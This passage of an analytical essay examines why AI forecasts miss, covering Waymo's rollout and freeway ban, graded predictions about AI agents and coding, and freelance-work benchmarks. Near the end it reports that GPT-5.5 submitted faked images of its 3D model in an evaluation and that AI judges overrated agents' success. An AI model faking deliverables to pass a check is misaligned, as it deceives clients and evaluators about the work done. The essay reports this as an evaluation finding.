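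The arrangement can also fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The company had programmed the cars to treat each one as a four-way stop, but some first sent a remote worker a request to confirm this. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo then changed the software so that the cars could proceed more decisively.

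It is hard to say whether cost alone ever held back driverless taxis. In 2018 Brooks thought their spread would depend partly on when their sensors became cheap. By his account, Waymo was taking in about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, and outside estimates of its fleet that August were roughly 1,800 cars. That is at most about $190,000 a year per car, from which the company has to pay for the vehicle, remote staff, cleaning, charging and research. Waymo's costs aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how far this falls short of covering them.

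### One city at a time

Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It operated in three cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025. By November 2026 it was running in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In each new area, the company tests in phases before it takes passengers, and it must get permits where state rules require them.

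Waymo's percentage growth has slowed. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate Waymo would probably reach a million weekly rides by early 2026. In November 2026 Fortune reported more than half a million, so the next doubling took up to a year and a half.

A shortage of cars does not seem to explain the slowdown. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, so the fleet tripled while rides roughly doubled. Rides per car fell from about 24 a day to perhaps 16. Some of the newer cars were probably still being tested, or were in cities where few people had started using the service. That would fit a company held back by the work of opening each city, but weak demand would produce the same figures.

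### A good safety record and a freeway ban

There is strong evidence that driverless cars can handle city streets. Waymo compared its cars' record over about 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the record of human drivers in the same areas. It estimated that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of more than 1,000.

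An outside study had largely similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers on a small sample. Two limits of the study, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), are that Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt, and that they did not use freeways during the period.

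Waymo then ran into trouble on freeways, where it had offered public rides for only about a year. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return.

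Waymo also recalled all 4,488 cars twice that month, once because they entered closed freeway lanes and once because they did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars entered closed lanes 11 times and that the company's filing gave no final remedy.

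Waymo's own decisions suggest that the freeway ban reflects a capability lag, although it is formally a permit problem, which would make it integration lag. California's order doesn't apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, yet the company stopped freeway rides there too. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, filed a recall in June and resumed later in the year, and the cars kept entering construction zones. The recall over hand signals also concerns capability, and that problem isn't limited to freeways, since police officers direct traffic on city streets too. The slow opening of new cities looks more like integration lag, while the remote workers are there because of a capability lag, which Waymo pays them to cover.

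The crash figures are consistent with this. A car can go millions of miles without injuring anyone and still fail to respond correctly to a row of cones, and that failure is enough for a regulator to keep it off the road.

### Separate dates for demonstrations and products

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, when his caution was unusual. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year, and for several robots he gave separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and a product. The table shows some of the predictions, with his grading from the two 2026 updates. The later update is *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

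| Prediction | Not before | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise seemed to offer this in 2023, but he does not count it because people intervened remotely |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Graded correct in mid-2026, eighteen months early |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early |
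| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration by mid-2026, so the product dates are in danger |

The last row dates capability and price separately, as the linked invoice forecasts did.

Brooks was clearly too pessimistic about the taxi service in San Francisco, at least from a passenger's point of view, because passengers could buy a ride without a driver in the car long before 2032. He does not fully concede the point, because the cars rely on remote workers and are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He has a case, since in 2018 "driverless" meant that nobody would need to help. For the prediction about 50 cities, he has relaxed his definition to include services with remote help.

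His good score is also partly due to the form of his predictions. A "not before" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so in a field where delays are common, nearly all such predictions will be correct. The prediction about 50 cities will count as correct whether the taxis arrive in 2029 or 2060, so it gives little help to someone who wants to know when they will arrive.

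Brooks may also have graded this prediction too soon. He reasoned that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50, about as much as it had grown in the past year. Some of those areas also contain several large cities. The Phoenix area, for example, includes Mesa and Chandler. Brooks will probably still be right, especially if the freeway problem slows Waymo down, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

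### Why a diagnosis needs a date

The main cause of a delay can change while a prediction is overdue. In 2021 a forecaster could correctly say that most American cities had no driverless taxis because the cars could not cope with unusual situations. By 2026 that was still a good explanation for the delay on freeways, but a poor one for cities with streets like Phoenix's that Waymo had not yet reached. An explanation of the delay therefore has to specify a date and, for cars, a type of road.

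The next forecast has to allow for the obstacle that will remain after the present one is removed. If Waymo's cars learn to recognise every closed lane in 2027, the company will still have to start service in the remaining cities and pay its remote staff. If American law let AI read mammograms without a radiologist, each hospital would still have to check whether the software worked on its own patients.

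## What graded forecasts about agents show

Hinton and the car makers made their predictions in talks and press releases, and graders later had to work out what they had meant. Since 2025, several forecasters have made predictions about AI agents with specific numbers and dates, then published their own grades. Some of these forecasts are about what agents can do and others are about how much people pay for them, so a grader can see whether the error was about capability or adoption.

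### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, ran a survey in which anyone could forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 forecasters came mostly from AI Digest's readers and followers on X. Nearly three quarters had professional or academic experience of AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, as Grace and colleagues define it, by 2030. One would expect a group like this to overestimate AI progress if it erred.

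The table gives the median forecasts and the results. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is the score human experts achieved, though a model can score above 1. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

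| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
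| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact. A forecast can be close to the final score, though, and still greatly misjudge the pace of progress. On SWE-bench, models had already reached 71.7 per cent, and the median forecaster expected a further gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was 9. On Cybench, the expected gain was 27 points and the actual gain was 47.

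The forecasters' written reasons help explain the errors. On Cybench, some did not extrapolate the trend, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. On SWE-bench, they argued that companies train models specifically for this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81 per cent, because models had between them solved 87 per cent of the problems.

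A difference of a few points may not mean much, because the benchmarks weren't measured consistently during the year. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. The starting FrontierMath score came from OpenAI, but the final one came from Epoch AI, which tends to get somewhat lower results.

Forecasters also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. They gave a 30 per cent chance that it would move chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and it did. OpenAI also raised its ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, which the forecasters had thought more likely than not. Nobody could grade a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

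### Revenue grew faster than AI enthusiasts expected

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024 rather than the correct year-end figure of about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

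A group that expected more from AI than almost anyone underestimated how fast customers would start paying for it. This doesn't fit the simple pattern in which capability arrives on time and adoption arrives late. Under that pattern, the benchmark forecasts for 2025 should have come true and the revenue forecast should have been too high.

This doesn't contradict the revenue gap Patel describes, because he compares revenue with the wages of the workers AI might replace, while the survey compares it with a forecast. Revenue can be ahead of the forecast and still far below what a truly capable system would bring in. In a 2026 discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the blog's author put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion a year, which he considered extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for systems as powerful as their benchmark scores imply.

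Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption. It rises when a firm pays for a pilot that never processes a real invoice, and when existing customers pay more. It depends on capability too, since programmers spent more as coding agents improved. The survey therefore shows that paid use grew faster than expected, but not how much work agents had taken over from people.

Forecasters erred in the opposite direction about public opinion. The median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did. Some forecasters who gave much higher figures had expected AI to disrupt the job market and alarm voters.

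### How AI 2027 measures its own pace

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which described month by month how AI might automate its own research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A grader who treats 2027 as their median would therefore judge the forecast too harshly.

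In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. The project gave this prediction a multiplier of 0.44.

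They then averaged the measures, first within categories and then across them, and got between 58 and 66 per cent, or "roughly 65%". The main results vary widely:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** The scenario had 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, up from 72. The best score was 74.5, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Coding time horizon:** This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, here 80 per cent. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace in a graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and against a corrected curve the figure is 104 per cent.
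- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Uplift:** The pace was only 17 per cent for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds people up, here in the software side of AI research.

The uplift figure mostly reflects a correction to the starting point. After publication, the authors decided that AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought, partly because a METR trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, and the authors later conclude that it really rose from 1.1 to 1.4. The increase of 0.3 matches the forecast, but 1.4 is only a third of the way from 1.3 to 1.6. Lifland and Kokotajlo made this point in their replies on Second Thoughts. They still count it as an error, but more about where AI stood in 2025 than about how fast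 it was improving.

### Computer assistants and coding agents

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users, but that specialised coding agents would begin to transform programming in the same period. Both predictions held up. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, attracted few users. By September, Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

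The contrast points to capability lag in the assistants. A person who wants to book a flight is a low-friction adopter, with no auditor to satisfy and no old database to connect. If people like this try an agent and don't come back, slow organisations can't be the reason. Price may have put them off, since the better agents were expensive, as the scenario predicted, but programmers paid for theirs. OSWorld scores tripled over the year in which the assistants struggled, but a model can complete much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, and a success rate of 73 per cent on simple tasks is low for a system that spends its user's money.

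### Should one multiplier cover everything?

The authors used the multiplier to move their dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The result depends on the averaging method. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace rises to 75 per cent and the median to 84 per cent. The authors preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central. That is reasonable, but at 84 per cent the period would have started in May 2027 instead of December.

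A bigger problem is that the average combines different kinds of lag. The category containing revenue and valuation was graded at 80 per cent. Since valuation was at 44 per cent, revenue must have been at about 116 per cent. The category's grade alone would suggest that the commercial side of the forecast was running late, but customers were paying more than predicted and investors had been slower to raise the company's valuation. By the spring of 2026 valuations had also caught up, according to Lifland's comments on Second Thoughts.

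A forecaster who revises dates with a single multiplier, averaged from capability and adoption, can reach the same new dates in two very different situations. Suppose capability advances at 90 per cent of the expected pace and adoption at 40 per cent. The dates for new capabilities hardly move, and firms may catch up suddenly. If the figures are reversed, the average is still 65 per cent, but future capabilities are far behind schedule and firms have already adopted most of what works.

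The single multiplier is still useful as a rough check on whether a detailed scenario is on track at all, which is how the paper describes its method. For diagnosis, two multipliers would be better, one based on benchmarks and uplift and the other on use and revenue. Neither should include valuation, because it reflects what investors expect.

### Dates that moved back and then forward

The authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The table shows their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

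| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first change mainly to faster growth in coding time horizons. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

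*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other methods, one of which extrapolates uplift. Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, meaning that engineers worked twice as fast, and thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it would arrive about six months sooner.

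In the other new method, the authors estimate a capability partly from the leading company's revenue, which is a measure of adoption. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The AI Transformation Gap Index needed a correction for a similar mixture of capability and adoption. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found reassuring. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

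In its August update, the AI Futures Project also regraded the scenario and put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. Events had probably sped up, but the project had also changed the comparison by dropping old predictions, including the SWE-bench one, where progress had been slow, and by grading public and internal uplift separately. It judged the scenario's description of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", very accurate, but a predicted drive by China's government to merge the country's AI projects had apparently not happened.

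The largest revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks' work with access to some of the company's internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. By their calculation, that was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

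All of them now expected an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's best human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. That is a lot to conclude from one assessment. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

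Even so, the sequence shows the risk of revising a forecast too far after a miss. In February the authors graded uplift in AI research at 17 per cent of the scenario's pace. By November they thought a closely related measure, the speed-up in progress due to AI, was ahead of the scenario. Most of that change came from new estimates of something nobody can observe directly, so neither grade was reliable enough to justify moving a forecast date by years.

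### Forecasts that fall due at the end of 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. The new questions also cover uplift, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They concern the whole year, so final grades won't be available until January 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring, experts, superforecasters and members of the public all expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5.

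In August, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave interim grades to its author's list of ten things that AI probably would not do by the end of the year. One was to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old, with only general-purpose software to help. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after months of play and some 112,000 steps. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. A forecaster who had seen only the May result might have concluded that AI could finish such a game but was hopelessly slow, yet a month later a better model had largely removed that problem.

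### Agents that might "join the workforce"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his January 2025 essay *Reflections* that "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

The word "may" makes this forecast hard to refute, and a handful of agents at one company would satisfy its first half. Coding agents did go to work at many software companies that year, so it is fair to count that half as true for programming. It was not true of office work in general, and the failure of the computer-using assistants suggests that the reason was a lack of capability.

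The second half is harder to meet. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but much of the gain did not reach the firms' output because colleagues took longer to review the code. Where this happened, agents had joined the workforce, but company output had changed much less than coding productivity, which is an outcome error. This error may also hide a capability lag, since they also found that more of the code needed revision.

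Adoption lag probably played a smaller part in 2025. Karpathy's remark that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December is too strong for a product that was earning hundreds of millions of dollars by September. But if even enthusiastic programmers felt that way, a cautious company lost little by waiting until 2026.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's best-known prediction is more precise. In a March 2025 interview, he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. The first deadline fell in September 2025.

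Amodei did not say whose code his prediction covered. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), chose the most generous reading, which counted only Anthropic's code. In September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams".

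Greenblatt used these statements and private conversations with staff to estimate that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and about 90 per cent on a minority of teams. The share would be closer to 90 per cent than 50 if it included scripts that are run once and thrown away. He thought most people would not count those, and concluded that the prediction had failed.

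Greenblatt also estimated how badly the prediction had failed. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half, so he assumed that Amodei had given the event a 65 per cent chance of happening within six months. Greenblatt himself expected it to take 9 to 15 months from the date of the prediction. He judged that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if both had stated full probabilities. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving twice as much probability to what happens. On this reading, Amodei gave a miss a 35 per cent chance, so a sceptic who gave it 80 per cent would be ahead by log₂ (0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. That is a modest loss, and a single forecast like this is little evidence of who is the better forecaster. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei had not clearly admitted the miss.

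By January 2026 Anthropic was close to meeting the prediction. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had not written any code himself for two months and put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". An Anthropic spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 per cent. If the top of that range was right, the prediction came true at Anthropic about four months late.

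Capability lag is the best explanation for this delay. Anthropic makes the agent, runs it at cost and employs people who are eager to use it, so it faces about as few obstacles to adoption as any company. If it could not get AI to write 90 per cent of its code in September 2025, a company with legal reviews and an old codebase could not have done so either. Some of the delay may have been habit, since teams within Anthropic differed so much, but those differences may also have arisen because some teams had harder problems.

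### The same prediction outside the laboratory

Most people who heard the prediction probably took it to mean software in general, and on that reading it was much further from the truth. Nolan mentions a January 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29 per cent of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports company and survey figures and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) gives the result of a later survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

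| Whose code | Period | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% | Code that AI was generating, according to the chief executive |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, by Greenblatt's estimate |
| 1,149 people surveyed by Sonar | 2025 | 42% | Code that AI wrote or "significantly assisted", by their own estimate |
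| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | Company-wide share, according to a spokesperson |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code, which engineers then approve |
| Developers surveyed by JetBrains | 2026 | 47% | Code that AI generated |

These figures are only loosely comparable. They put Google level with Anthropic in autumn 2025, although Anthropic's engineers were the ones giving up typing code, so the two companies probably count differently. When a programmer accepts a suggested end to a line, one company may count it as AI-written code and another may not.

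The gap between the laboratories and everyone else is too large for definitions alone to explain. Cross reports that 90 per cent of the developers in the JetBrains survey used coding agents every week, yet on average AI wrote less than half of their code. Since outside firms can buy Claude Code too, much of the gap is probably adoption lag. Some of it may be capability lag, because an agent that works well on Anthropic's own recent software may do badly with a bank's thirty-year-old programs, much as the Fordson tractor could plough a wheat field but not cultivate corn.

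The cause of the shortfall also changed over time. In September 2025, limited capability and slow adoption together kept the industry below 90 per cent. Most companies would not have handed over their coding within months even if agents had been better, and those keen to do so would have run into the same limits as Anthropic. By late 2026, agents could write most of the code at two leading companies, so the remaining shortfall elsewhere is due more to slow adoption.

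### Lines of code and the engineers who remain

Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought his prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He had never said the company would. His listeners had assumed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, the company would need only 10% of the engineers.

This doesn't follow, for two reasons. First, engineers do much besides writing code. If writing code takes 30 per cent of their time and AI does 90 per cent of it without needing their attention, they save 27 per cent of their time and can do about 1.4 times as much. Second, AI's share of the code can rise without saving anyone any work. If a team still writes its usual 100 lines a day, and an agent adds 900 lines of tools and tests that nobody would have bothered to write before, AI writes 90 per cent of the team's code but the engineers have as much work as before. Redwood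 Research makes a similar point about low-value code that takes little effort to produce, and Greenblatt guessed that a 90 per cent share would make engineers less than twice as productive. One reader replied that good companies merge only code that is worth having, and that the gain should be at least fourfold.

According to the Decrypt article, Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 show that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That human input could range from one sentence of direction to a thorough rewrite. The 88 per cent figure reflects a capability lag if people are fixing mistakes, but better models might not reduce it much if people are deciding what to build, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue when they compare knowledge work to a sandwich.

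Amodei has since made the harder prediction as well. He said at Davos in January 2026, according to Nolan, that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, which means by January 2027 at the latest. DeepMind's 88 per cent figure suggests that at least one leading laboratory will not get there in time, though the word "might" again makes the prediction hard to mark wrong.

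### Sorting the misses

The table leaves out revenue, Cybench and OSWorld, where the results exceeded the forecasts.

| Prediction | What happened | Best label | Confidence in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025 (AI 2027) and 88% by the end of the year (survey) | 74.5% and 80.9% | Capability lag | High, because slow firms and high prices can't hold down a benchmark score much |
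| Uplift in AI research (AI 2027) | 17% of the expected pace in February 2026 | Capability lag, mixed with a mistaken starting point | Low, because the estimates changed so much |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025 (AI 2027) | October 2025 | None, because investors set the price | – |
| Agents change what companies produce in 2025 (Altman) | Partly true for software, not for other office work | Capability lag, with some outcome error in software | Moderate, because the wording is vague |
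| AI writes 90% of code at Anthropic by September 2025 (Amodei) | About 50% in October, 70–90% in January | Capability lag | Fairly high, though the shares are estimates |
| AI writes 90% of all code by September 2025 (the broad reading) | Well under half on most measures | Capability and adoption lag, with no single binding cause | Moderate |
| The same, still unfulfilled in late 2026 | 47% in one survey | Mainly adoption lag | Low to moderate, because nobody has measured the whole industry |
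| Anthropic will need far fewer engineers (Amodei's listeners) | No mass dismissals by September 2025 | Outcome error | Moderate, because AI's share of the code was still below 90% |
| 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem (survey) | About 0.6% | Outcome error | Low, because many respondents seem to have picked a round number |

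## What controlled tests can isolate

In an office, an AI agent's mistakes, an auditor's doubts and clerks' habits may all delay automation. Researchers can isolate the agent's mistakes with a test in which nothing else can cause failure. They give the agent a real piece of work, the files it needs and permission to use the software, then judge the result as a customer or employer would. Nobody has to approve a purchase or change a routine. If the work is not good enough, there is a capability lag. If it is good enough but hardly anyone uses the agent, the delay is adoption lag.

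The "can" forecast for invoices has this form, since an agent processes 1,000 invoices from five firms and nobody corrects it. AutomationBench, which *ShellBench* (2026) describes, comes fairly close to this test. It consists of 600 business workflows in 47 simulated applications, with misleading records and company rules mixed in, and a program checks whether the agent has left the records in the right state. But a simulation contains only the complications its makers thought of, so it may omit some that occur in real firms, such as a supplier whose bills always go to the Leeds depot.

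### Freelance projects, judged as a client would judge them

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that people were paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) starts with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork and excludes those it could not test fairly, such as local photography, which requires someone to be there, and search-engine optimisation, which takes time to show results.

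They then hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work, for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

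An agent receives the brief and the files. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The judges agreed 94 per cent of the time. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best of the six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Its successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 46 per cent of the deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. Some videos were far too short, for example 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

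### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

The record rose to 4.17 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and then, in July 2026, to 16.1 per cent with Claude Fable 5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models do not account for all of this. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed the other 22.

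A forecaster who looked only at the low automation rate of October 2025 could easily have missed some progress. When judges compared two agents' work and chose the one closer to an acceptable result, newer models generally beat older ones, even though both usually failed.

### Using the scores to diagnose a miss

Suppose somebody had predicted that agents would do a third of freelance computer projects by the end of 2025. Before looking at the index, a forecaster might give capability lag a probability of 0.5, as in the invoice example. The forecaster might also give a best score below 3 per cent a probability of 0.9 if agents are not capable, and 0.05 if capable agents are going unused. Seeing such a score would then raise the probability of capability lag to about 0.95.

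This result strengthens the earlier reading of Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Outside software, the best agents failed at nearly all the projects even with no barriers to their use. The score is weaker evidence about narrow office tasks, since an agent that cannot animate a film might still be able to process an invoice.

For 2026, the diagnosis depends on what share of projects the forecaster predicted agents would do unaided. If agents can complete only 41 per cent of projects unaided, they cannot be doing 60 per cent unaided, however much clients want to use them. The table applies this reasoning to three invented predictions about the kinds of project in the index.

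| Predicted share that agents do alone by the end of 2026 | When the best score reached it | Likely cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | By July | Mainly adoption lag, if clients could have switched within about six months |
| 30% | By November | Capability and adoption lag, since clients had about seven weeks to switch |
| 60% | Not yet | Capability lag |

These limits are probably too generous for freelance work as a whole, because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. They also apply only to agents working alone, and an agent that fails to finish a project may still save a professional many hours.

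At 41 per cent, it can make sense to try an agent first and hire a person if it fails. On a project of median length, this would save the client an average of 4.7 hours of professional work (0.413 × 11.5). At 2.5 per cent, the saving was only 17 minutes, and the judges needed an average of 11 minutes to check the result, with a professional's version beside them for comparison. Leaving price aside, clients therefore lost almost nothing by ignoring agents in 2025, but may be losing a good deal by ignoring the best of them now.

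### Work that passes a check but not a client

Mazeika and colleagues use human judges because cheaper methods produced misleading results. When they scored projects against a checklist, they found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. 新智元 reports that in the Center for AI Safety's trials, AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model.

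Software has the same problem. Many coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, use automated tests to decide whether a change to a program works. The maintainers of a shared project may still refuse a passing change because it is hard to read, duplicates something the project already has, or lacks documentation.

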